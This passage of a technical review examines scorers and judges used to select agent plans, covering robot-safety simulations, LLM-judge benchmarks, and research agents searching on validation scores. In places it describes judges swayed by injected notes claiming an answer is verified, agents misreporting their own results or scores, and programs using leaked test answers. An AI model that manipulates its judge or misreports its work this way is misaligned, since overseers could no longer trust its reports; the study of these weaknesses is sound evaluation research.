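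The researchers introduced errors only into the predictions. They either added noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran ten episodes of each of 60 task cases and counted an episode as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule. With one candidate, and so no selection, the robot safely completed 43.8% of episodes and broke a rule in 10.3%. The table shows the results with 75 candidates. Its last two columns are for soft best-of-N, at the λ the paper highlights for each error.

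| Predictions used for scoring | Best-of-N: safe completion | Best-of-N: rule broken | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Best-of-N averaged 47.0% safe completion across the three errors. Overall, search with a faulty scorer still did better than no search, but the gain was about half that from accurate predictions.

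Some groups of tasks showed a decline. On the hardest tasks involving nearby human hands, when the predictions exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. In a larger set of episodes, it fell from 77% to 64%. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the predicted positions were noisy, success fell from five of ten episodes at N = 5 to one of ten at N = 75. The researchers selected these cases after seeing the results, so the cases show that declines can occur but not how common they are. In the tasks with human hands, the average predicted score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so that case does not fit the usual definition of overoptimization.

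The clearest evidence of the mechanism comes from decisions in which the robot chose a movement that the scorer wrongly predicted to be safe. With noisy positions, the researchers took a fixed set of decisions and varied only the number of saved candidates available for each one. They then chose the movement with the most progress among those the scorer predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A stricter rule based on the same predictions could not have removed these choices, because the scorer had predicted that they were safe.

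Soft selection raised safe completion by about four points for each of the two errors in the arm's response and by about one point for noisy positions. With 600 episodes per setting, the standard error of such a difference is nearly three points if the episodes are independent. The best value of λ also differed between the errors, and the researchers compared the values on the same tasks they used to report the gains. Soft selection with faulty predictions scored higher than best-of-N with accurate ones. This is possible because the accurate predictions covered only the next five control steps, too few to show whether the whole task will succeed.

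Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the relative weights of safety and progress in the score. Fitting the new weights requires saved decisions for which the accurate simulator has evaluated every candidate. On tasks not used for fitting, the new weights raised safe completion from 52.3% to 53.9% when the predicted arm responded too strongly, but lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly.

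Larger declines may be possible when the scorer is learned. Khattar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bakshi and Bose in which planners sampled possible actions and scored them with rewards learned from human preferences. By their account, this planning reduced the true return by up to 76%, and best-of-N could perform worse than taking a single action.

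## Tests of the scorers themselves

Repeating search experiments for every new scorer takes a lot of compute. A less demanding test compares a scorer's ratings with expert labels or known outcomes on a fixed set of agent runs, called trajectories. This measures the scorer's accuracy on those runs, but a search acts on the runs the scorer rates highest, which may be quite different from the ones in the test.

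### Expert labels for web agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by agents using four language models on 351 web tasks, which included shopping, forum posts and office software. Six researchers who study web agents examined each run's screenshots, actions and written reasoning. They recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. A second annotator relabelled one agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the original label for success in 89.3% of cases.

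The researchers then tested 12 LLM judges. Three came from earlier projects, and nine used a simpler prompt that included the final page as either a screenshot or a text description of its elements. In the table, recall is the share of successful runs that the scorer accepts (the true positive rate in the earlier formulas).

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
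| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No LLM judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The rule-based checks were more precise but rejected 44% of the successful runs. In one task, an agent had to find the national park closest to Maine's largest city. It named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the check rejected the answer because it required the park's name alone.

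A planner that accepts or rejects plans needs both numbers, since in Iyengar's formula precision limits its eventual success and recall affects how many attempts it needs. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time, the formula gives these success rates:

| Attempts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 69% | 75% |
| 20 | 70% | 83% |

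The judge does better for up to seven attempts because it rejects fewer correct plans. From eight attempts on, its lower precision outweighs this advantage.

Like any scorer of this kind, the GPT-4o judge is less precise on harder tasks. If only 10% of attempts succeeded and the judge still accepted successful and failed attempts at the same rates, its precision would drop from 70% to 37%.

The low recall of the rule-based checks also affects search experiments. Koh and colleagues used VisualWebArena's check both as their oracle scorer and to measure success. On that benchmark, Lù and colleagues' experts accepted 35.9% of the GPT-4o agent's runs, but the rules accepted only 17.4%. Koh and colleagues' 43.5% success rate with the oracle may therefore be well below what an expert would have found.

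Expert labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had apparently marked as successful, and judged eight to be failures. In one, the user wanted an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, but even 14% would matter when comparing judges that differ by a few points.

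### How newer judges score

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 292 AgentRewardBench runs, 32% of which had succeeded. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 (with and without extended reasoning) had 77–89% precision, so the 70% ceiling no longer holds. But their recall was 35–65%, lower than any LLM judge's in the 2025 study. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the newer judges were tested on a subset of the runs and without screenshots.

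Some of the difference between judges comes from where they draw the line between success and failure. Subramanian also tested decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without generating text. A small one, Kev-4B, had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%, much like the 2025 judges. At a threshold high enough to match the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell to 29.3%. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.887 for Kev-4B, 0.874 for Haiku and 0.933 for Opus.

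Side effects remain hard to detect. When generative judges assessed whether a run had side effects, their F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 27–34%, although only 19 runs in the sample had them. A shopping agent that orders the right kettle but also an unwanted toaster could therefore still score highly.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 931 phone-agent runs labeled by graduate students, just over half of them successful. It combined six judging methods with five language models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best result came from Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt and up to 48 screenshots spread across the run. More elaborate methods did not do consistently better.

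Judges can do much worse on difficult runs than they do on average. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of agents that operate computers and phones. Leading judges looked adequate on the full set, but on the hard subset the best judge scored below 70% and the average judge scored 52%.

### Choosing between two plans

Judging which of two plans is better is a different task from accepting or rejecting one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench from 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that call software tools. The scorer has to pick the better run in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs fall into four families:

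- Complex planning (484 pairs): the agent has to divide a request into steps, call the right tools and keep up with any changes to the request.
- Error recovery (361 pairs): a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to find out why instead of repeating the call.
- Irrelevant or unavailable tools (275 pairs): no tool can help, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it cannot do the task.
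- Safety refusal (51 pairs): the agent should refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

The worse run in each pair is a hard negative, meaning it resembles a good run so closely that length and formatting don't reveal that it is worse. About 70% of the runs in the dataset are ordinary attempts by several models. Fixed rules produced another 8% by introducing mistakes, such as a changed budget or a pointless retry. For the remaining 22%, a language model made small edits to high-scoring runs, changing what the agent told the user but leaving the recorded tool calls and results intact. In the kettle task, the agent in an edited run might still order the 24-dollar kettle but tell the user it cost 19 dollars.

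Language models also supplied the labels. They rated each run three times from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired runs with different median ratings, then had another judge confirm which was better. In an audit of 291 pairs, two people largely agreed with each other on the better run (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71–0.86), but this doesn't measure how well they agreed with the language models' labels.

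The researchers compared three types of scorer. Discriminative reward models give each run a number, generative reward models write a critique and choose between two runs, and LLM judges do the same without special training. The table shows the best average result for each type, plus GPT-5's.

| Scorer | Average | Hard planning, several user requests | Error recovery | Irrelevant tools | Safety refusal |
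|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, LLM judge | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5, LLM judge | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 84.8% |
| Inf-ORM 70B, discriminative | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 66.9% | 58.5% |
| RRM-32B, generative | 66.5% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 61.2% | 60.3% |

The averages are close, but the scorers have different weaknesses. GPT-5 was the best at recognising good refusals but did worse than guessing on the hardest planning pairs. Qwen-Plus generated 17.5% of the runs, so a bias for or against its own style could have affected its result.

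Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply on long ones, and above 32,000 several scorers did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for LLM judges, which have to read both runs at once. However, the evidence at that length is thin because few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens. The longest single run has about 30,000, and even the hardest planning runs average only about 6,500. When length was measured in conversation turns instead, LLM judges still averaged 65.8% beyond 30 turns, while discriminative models fell to 52.0%.

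Wang, Hu and colleagues also checked whether scorers that were more accurate on these pairs improved search more. An agent based on Qwen3-32B made four attempts at each task in BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, and each scorer chose one attempt.

| Selection by | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7% | 49.4 |
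| Skywork reward model | 66.5% | 52.1 |
| RRM-32B | 66.5% | 52.4 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 54.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 55.1 |
| Oracle | – | 61.5 |

More accurate scorers gave larger gains. Qwen-Plus achieved almost half of the possible improvement over random choice, even though it picks the worse run in 30% of difficult pairs. With only five scorers and four candidates, this comparison isn't enough to tell whether the relationship holds in larger searches.

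### Choosing the next step

Searches that build plans one step at a time need to compare individual steps. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this comparison with 984 cases drawn from four tool-use benchmarks. Each case contains the history so far, a description of the tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one.

The cases come from two sampling methods. In offline sampling, a model receives the opening steps of a reference solution and proposes the next one. If its proposal differs from the reference, the two actions form a case. This isolates a single mistake, but the model's action might also have been correct. In online sampling, an agent attempts the whole task. If it fails, a language model finds the first wrong step and writes a correction. These cases include errors that build on earlier ones, but their labels depend on the language model's diagnosis.

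The researchers then used three commercial language models to check whether each "correct" action was really better. They kept the cases that all three approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people review some of the rest. In a sample of 100 verified cases, people agreed with 96% of the labels.

| Type of scorer | Average accuracy | Accuracy on BFCL cases |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial language models (3) | 73.2–75.1% | 40.8–45.9% |
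| Open language models (7) | 43.4–63.0% | 30.1–47.2% |
| Process reward models for mathematics or websites (4) | 49.2–52.8% | 36.9–53.0% |
| Process reward models fine-tuned for tools (2) | 57.1–63.2% | 47.7–57.7% |
| Process reward model for tools, reinforcement learning (1) | 78.6% | 86.4% |

Process reward models trained for mathematics or web tasks did little better than guessing when scoring tool use. The model trained for tool use with reinforcement learning had the highest average score, despite having only 4 billion parameters.

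Its lead comes entirely from the BFCL cases, which supplied part of its training data. It averages 76% on the other three benchmarks, compared with 84–85% for the commercial models. Those models did worse than guessing on BFCL, even though two of them had helped to verify the labels. The BFCL cases may depend on fine details of the tools. In one example, a file-copying command works only within the current folder, so the agent must change folder first. Or the labels may follow conventions that a scorer can learn only from similar cases.

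Li and colleagues also used models to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, two of the benchmarks that supplied ToolPRMBench's cases. Models that scored well on ToolPRMBench gave larger gains, while those with less than 50% accuracy often made results worse than no search. This supports using ToolPRMBench to reject poor scorers, though not necessarily for tasks unlike those it was built from.

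### Recurring errors

Judges sometimes believe an agent's own account of what it did. In AgentRewardBench, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Subramanian measured a similar effect on single answers by adding to wrong answers a sentence claiming that the writer had checked them against the official solution. When Kev-4B rated answers one at a time, the added sentence reversed 25.3% of its correct verdicts. More robust decision models, which compared answers in pairs, reversed at most 5.1% of theirs.

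Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge would prevent some of these errors but can also remove useful information. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' tests with three screenshots per run, showing the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and did not change Qwen2.5-VL's.

Length and style also influence verdicts. On RM-Bench, a set of paired answers, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the correct answer was. The gap for decision models ranged from 12.9 to 33.1 points. For Jev, one of these models, the gap almost disappeared when GPT-5.6 first wrote a reference answer and Jev only checked whether each answer agreed with it. This remedy suits questions with a single answer, but many agent tasks have no single answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe an "effort bias" in which judges of agents prefer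 runs with unnecessary tool calls to direct answers.

Missed constraints are another common error. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined 78 phone runs that at least four of five judging methods misjudged with Qwen2.5-VL. In 27, the judges overlooked a condition, such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot, and in another 27 they accepted an incomplete result. With GPT-5-mini, most of the 48 shared errors were successful runs that the judges rejected. The most frequent cause was relying on the last screenshot when the evidence of success appeared earlier.

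Text addressed to the judge can be more damaging. Subramanian added a note to each wrong answer telling the judge that the answer was verified and deserved the better rating. All the judges had instructions to ignore such claims.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Five most resistant decision models | 0.0–4.7% |
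| Nine other decision models | 16.7–49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model | 77.3% |

General accuracy does not guarantee resistance to the note. Mercury-Decide was among the most accurate decision models but also the most vulnerable, at 49.0%. The note raised Haiku's accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the model treated it as a sign of a bad answer. Testing a fixed note also understates the danger, since a seller could try many wordings.

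### Which accuracy matters for search

Judges with equal accuracy can make different kinds of error. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both 88.8% accurate when judging runs on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, but their precision was 93.7% and 80.2%. When Wang, Gu and colleagues used these verdicts as rewards to train an agent, its best success rate on the easy tasks was 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen. This is only weak evidence that precision matters in training, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end. A judge's F1 predicted how well it ranked agents by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its precision did not, because false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in an average.

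Scoring errors do not cancel out in best-of-N. Suppose half of an agent's plans are correct. Scorer A ranks a tenth of the correct plans below all other plans, and Scorer B ranks a tenth of the wrong plans above all other plans. Otherwise, both rank every correct plan above every wrong one. Each has a pairwise accuracy of 90%, and with the best threshold each classifies 95% of plans correctly.

| Candidates | Success with Scorer A | Success with Scorer B |
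|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 91% | 77% |
| 8 | 99% | 66% |
| 16 | Over 99% | 44% |
| 64 | Over 99% | 4% |

The scorers are equally good with two candidates because pairwise accuracy fully determines the result there. If p is the chance that a plan is correct and A is the pairwise accuracy on plans for the same task, then

P(success) = p² + 2p(1 − p)A.

With more candidates, Scorer A's mistakes do little harm, since the search can usually choose another correct plan. But whenever Scorer B overrates a wrong plan, the search chooses it. A trial with four or eight candidates, as in the Plan-RewardBench and ToolPRMBench studies, would show a clear benefit from Scorer B but would not show how it performs with 16.

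A calibration test would not reveal the problem either. Suppose Scorer B gives correct plans 0.95, the overrated wrong plans 0.99 and the rest 0. If the test groups all scores above 0.9, the plans in that group would have an average score of 0.954, and 91% of them would be correct. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between score and accuracy over all plans, would be about 0.024, equal to the second-best result among Subramanian's 18 judges. Calibration still helps a planner decide when to ask a stronger judge.

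Subramanian's results also rank the judges differently depending on the measure. Opus had the worst calibration error of the generative judges (0.087) but was the best at choosing a correct answer from 16 (94.6% success). GPT-5.6 without reasoning beat Haiku by 84.4% to 70.1% on the pairs in JudgeBench, but they were almost level when choosing from 16 (74.4% and 75.7%). The two tests used different problems, and the judges rated the 16 answers separately instead of comparing them, so the change of format may explain part of this difference.

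The rating scale also matters. When the generative judges used whole numbers from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 of the 16 answers tied for the top score. A scale from 1 to 100 reduced this to between 2 and 4. A coarse scale may therefore hide differences in quality that a judge can detect.

Test sets can also be too small to include the flawed plans that a scorer rates highly. If one plan in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the top score, a set of 292 runs has only a 25% chance of including such a plan, while a search that compares 64 candidates on each of 100 tasks would generate about six. A more relevant test would run the search on tasks with known outcomes, using the intended generator and number of candidates. If experts have to supply the labels, they need to check only the winning plan for each task, so 100 tasks would require 100 labels however many candidates the search compares.

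## Records of research agents that search on a validation score

Benchmarks for machine-learning research agents test a scorer during an actual search. The agent compares programs by their validation scores, and the benchmark then grades its final choice on test data the agent never saw. The test result shows how much of the improvement in validation score carried over to new data.

Each candidate plan is a program that trains a model and makes predictions with it. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can draft a program from scratch, improve one that works, or debug one that crashed. The agent chooses which program to work on next based on the validation scores of those tried so far.

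*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) is a benchmark for this work built from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model. *ScienceFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. An agent wins a medal if its test score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. According to *EurekAgent* (2026), the official setting allows 24 hours and one GPU. When the benchmark launched, the best agent won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions.

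### Search policies and the final choice

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy search, which keeps improving the best program so far, with Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search. With the drafting, improving and debugging prompts of an earlier agent, AIDE, the other two did no better than greedy search. Combining new prompts with tree search raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on a set of mostly easier competitions. The quality of the proposals had limited the agent more than the search policy had.

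Agents also lost medals through their choice of final program. In *AIRA2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report that selecting the final program by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9–13 percentage points. In the runs that gained a medal this way, the agent had already generated a better program but did not submit it.

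This figure probably overstates what a better selector could gain, because the experiment used the same test scores to choose the program and to grade it. A program that scored well on the test set by luck would be chosen and then graded on that same lucky score. The figure also covers only the final choice of program. The search still used validation scores, so the experiment doesn't show which programs an agent with better feedback would have generated.

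Hambardzumyan and colleagues list several reasons why a validation score can mislead. Agents that report their own scores can choose a measurement method that makes them look better. Each program may use a different random split of the data, so a program can win because its validation examples were easy. Reusing the same examples can favour programs that suit those particular examples. The scoring code can also contain bugs.

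One such bug occurred in a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The agent's program stored the correct outcomes as names, but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible outcomes. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly 0, a perfect result, whatever the model predicted, so the search treated this unremarkable program as the best one.

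A false score can affect other programs too. MARS rescales its scores so that the worst program so far gets 0 and the best gets 1. If real programs score between 0.80 and 0.84 and a faulty one reports 1.00, the best real program's rescaled score drops from 1 to 0.2. The differences between real programs shrink to a fifth of their former size, so the scores steer the search less strongly toward the better ones.

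### Hidden evaluation in AIRA2

AIRA2 takes the scoring away from the agent. Before the search starts, its software randomly divides the labelled data into three fixed parts:

- The agent trains its models on 80% of the data.
- Another 10% provides the scores that guide the search. The agent cannot see the labels. When it submits a program, separate software computes the score and returns only that number.
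- The last 10% decides which program to submit. Neither the agent nor the search receives these scores.

The competition's own test set stays separate. AIRA2 scores every program on the same split, so a change in the score cannot come from a change in the examples. This leaves less training data, because AIRA2 does not retrain its final model on the 20% it held back.

The search is evolutionary. Eight workers, each with its own GPU, modify programs from a shared population, and about 15% of the time a worker combines two programs instead. With N programs in the population, the one ranked r becomes a parent with probability proportional to

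(N − r + 1)^(1/T), with T = 0.2.

In a population of ten, the search picks the top program as the parent 45% of the time and any of the bottom five only 2% of the time in total. Because selection uses ranks, an absurdly high score has no more influence than a narrow lead. But a faulty program in first place would still be the starting point for almost half of the new programs, so trustworthy scores are important throughout the search.

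Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions. Their main measure is percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent beats. The ablations, which remove or reduce one component at a time, all use Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 71.8 | 76.0 |
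| One GPU instead of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single-response prompts instead of agents that debug interactively | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Independent attempts instead of evolution | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| No hidden evaluation | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Removing hidden evaluation hurt performance most at 72 hours. The paper's table shows a drop of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although its text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The standard errors are about three to four points, so the effect is large in both sets of figures. The interactive agents helped most early on, with an advantage of 5.5 points after three hours and 2.3 after 72.

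The strongest competing agent, CobraAgent, had a percentile rank of 72.7 after 24 hours, almost nine points below AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1. But CobraAgent used one GPU and AIRA2 used eight. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 GPU-hours, its percentile rank was 71.7. CobraAgent also won more medals at 24 hours (78.9% against 72.2%), though fewer of them were gold. The ablations are better evidence for hidden evaluation than this comparison because they keep the model and the rest of the system the same.

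An agent can get a false score even when the labels are hidden. Hambardzumyan and colleagues audited AIRA2's programs on another benchmark and found that some had used outside data containing the test answers.

### Noise or memorization

Earlier studies reported that research agents' test results peaked and then declined as the search continued, and attributed the decline to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was inconsistent evaluation, which let faulty programs and programs with lucky data splits win. They argue that the agents had not memorized the validation data, by which the paper means fitting the peculiarities of particular examples.

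To test for overfitting, they chose the final program by the same scores that guided the search. Test results kept improving over 72 hours, whereas they should have got progressively worse if the search had been overfitting to the examples behind those scores. Choosing the final program on the untouched 10% instead made only a marginal difference. Choosing by test score would have gained about four more percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

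A fixed split makes comparisons more precise because an easy set of examples raises both scores, not just one. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate, and each program scores its own model on a different 1,000 examples. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If both models are scored on the same 1,000 examples, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them, the standard error falls to 1.0 point.

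The ablation is less conclusive about what went wrong in earlier agents. Removing hidden evaluation let the agent choose its own splits, see the validation labels, run its own scoring code and report the result. Any of these could have caused the loss. An agent that can see the labels has more opportunity to fit them than one that receives only a single number per program, so finding no overfitting with hidden labels doesn't rule it out when the labels were visible. An experiment that fixed the split but left the labels visible would help to separate these explanations.

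The reported decline is also small. Without hidden evaluation, AIRA2's score went from 56.8 at 24 hours to 56.3 at 72 hours, a change well within the margin of error, and its medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The results show more clearly that two more days of search brought almost no benefit without hidden evaluation, while the full system gained about four points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more compute.

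### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Another way to test for overfitting is to vary the amount of selection data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) does this with small Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. Software scores the new versions on n questions and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. The loop normally uses the same n questions for all 20 rounds. Accuracy on another 600 questions, which the loop never uses, serves as an estimate of true accuracy.

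In their model of one round, the measured gain of rewrite k is

Δₖ + c + ηₖ.

Δₖ is the true gain of rewrite k, which varies between rewrites with mean μ and standard deviation s. The error ηₖ is specific to rewrite k and has standard deviation e. All four rewrites share the error c, because they are compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. c does not change which rewrite wins, but it can change whether the winner appears to beat the current instruction.

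As with the optimizer's curse, part of the winner's lead over the average rewrite is luck and disappears on new questions, an effect called regression to the mean. The share of the lead that remains is s² / (s² + e²). After the loop's first round, the average rewrite made the instruction worse in every setting that Hu and Tang measured, by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Only 4–39% of these later rewrites improved the instruction.

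This example assumes that the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points (μ = −5) and that true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points. The noise is 6 points with 16 questions, which is realistic for these tasks, and 1.5 points with 256. All entries except the percentages are averages over many rounds, in points.

| | 16 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured lead over the average rewrite | 6.9 | 3.5 |
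| Share of the lead that is real | 20% | 80% |
| Winner's real lead | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Winner's measured gain over the current instruction | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| Winner's real gain | −3.6 | −2.2 |

With 16 questions, the loop will often accept the top-scoring rewrite, which on average looks like an improvement but is harmful. With 256, it will usually keep the current instruction.

The model matched the data well on average. For rewrites accepted in the first round, when the questions had not been used for any earlier choice, the measured gain with 16 questions exceeded the real gain by 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. Predictions for single settings were off by several points.

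Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study, with its design and hypotheses fixed in advance. It had eight runs in each setting and covered three tasks: two involved classifying short questions or messages, and one involved solving school mathematics problems. By the end, the loop's own score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13–20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1–5 points with 256. In one setting with 16 questions, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, a drop within the margin of error.

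More selection questions also led to better instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, where the real gain for the smaller model rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256. On the mathematics problems, the gain did not rise significantly.

These loops already had several of AIRA2's safeguards. The questions were fixed, software outside the model did the scoring, and the wrong answers shown to the model came from a separate set. The search scores still became inflated when there were few questions, although accuracy did not clearly decline. This fits AIRA2's finding that a fixed evaluation can support continued progress, but it also shows that the search score can overstate progress on the test set. Inflation should be smaller in competitions where 10% of the data is thousands of examples.

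### Stricter acceptance rules

If most rewrites are harmful, an obvious remedy is to demand a larger measured gain before accepting one. When the noise is independent, the best threshold for a single round is

−μe² / s².

For the example above, this requires a measured gain of 20 points with 16 questions, but only 1.25 points with 256. It also requires good estimates of μ and s, which a developer has to get from earlier runs with much more evaluation data.

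Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the ordinary greedy rule, which accepts any measured gain:

- A significance test accepted a rewrite only if its lead was unlikely to be due to chance. On TREC with 16 questions, this gave up 7.4 points of accuracy for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.
- A rule that estimated true gains from a pilot study ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance with 16 questions. The difference was within the margin of error.
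- Choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below, also within the margin.

A rule strict enough to block later mistakes may also reject real improvements in the first rewrite. Much of the benefit in these loops came early, and on TREC, 75–100% of the first rewrites improved on the original one-sentence instruction.

Reusing the questions may make greedy acceptance stricter than it appears. Once an instruction has won partly by luck, every later rewrite must beat its inflated score. With 16 questions, the inflation in the later rounds was 13.6 points, so a rewrite without the same luck would need a real advantage of about that size to look better. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as a cause. Drawing new questions each round would prevent lock-in, but it did not raise the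 final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three runs.

Larger selection sets also have a drawback, because each candidate takes longer to score. Hu and Tang examined GEPA, an existing program that evolves instructions, with a fixed number of scoring calls. It built up 91 candidates with 16 validation questions but only nine with 256. The real gain on TREC was about the same (18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256), but the reported gain with 16 questions was 26.5 points too high.

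For an honest report of progress, the study recommends scoring the first and last instructions on questions the loop never used. With 64 such questions, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-question loop uses to score its candidates. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Detecting an improvement of two or three points would still take a few hundred questions. The study tested only instructions, not agents or programs, and used small models.

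### Elaborate search against simple baselines

Research agents with published results often differ in model, tools and budget as well as search policy. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the policy by giving six agents the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and experiment software. Each agent ran 100 experiments on each of 18 research tasks. The agents saw only validation results, and at the end the software tested the program with the best validation result. Improvements are fractions of the full range of each task's metric.

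| Agent | Search policy | Average test improvement | Average gap between validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Independent lines of work | 0.132 | 0.036 |
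| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The greedy agent performed about as well as the most elaborate one. The gaps between validation and test scores were 13–30% of the improvements, so the validation scores were useful but far from exact. Because the gap is an absolute difference, it doesn't show whether the validation scores were too high or too low.

AIRA's last place is weak evidence against Monte Carlo tree search. Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor and supporting tools to make the comparison fair. But AIRA comes from the study by Toledo and colleagues, in which better prompts and tools made tree search effective. The comparison measures how the policies perform with one shared set of tools, which may not suit them equally.

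Greedy search did best on tasks where small changes often helped, but it came sixth of seven agents on tasks where most changes failed. The highest average result, 0.208, went to a new agent that starts greedily and branches out from several earlier programs once progress stalls. However, the researchers designed it after seeing how the other agents did on the same 18 tasks, and its lead is small, so it needs testing on new tasks. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, found that broad exploration did better. In the larger study, the variety of programs an agent tried had no significant relation to its result.

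In one AIRA2 run, the agent kept a change that a greedy rule would have discarded. The task was a competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, and the agent's score fell when it added a secondary prediction task. The training log showed that the model had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours available and was still improving, which the score alone didn't show. So the agent trained a larger model for longer and reached medal level. The researchers chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

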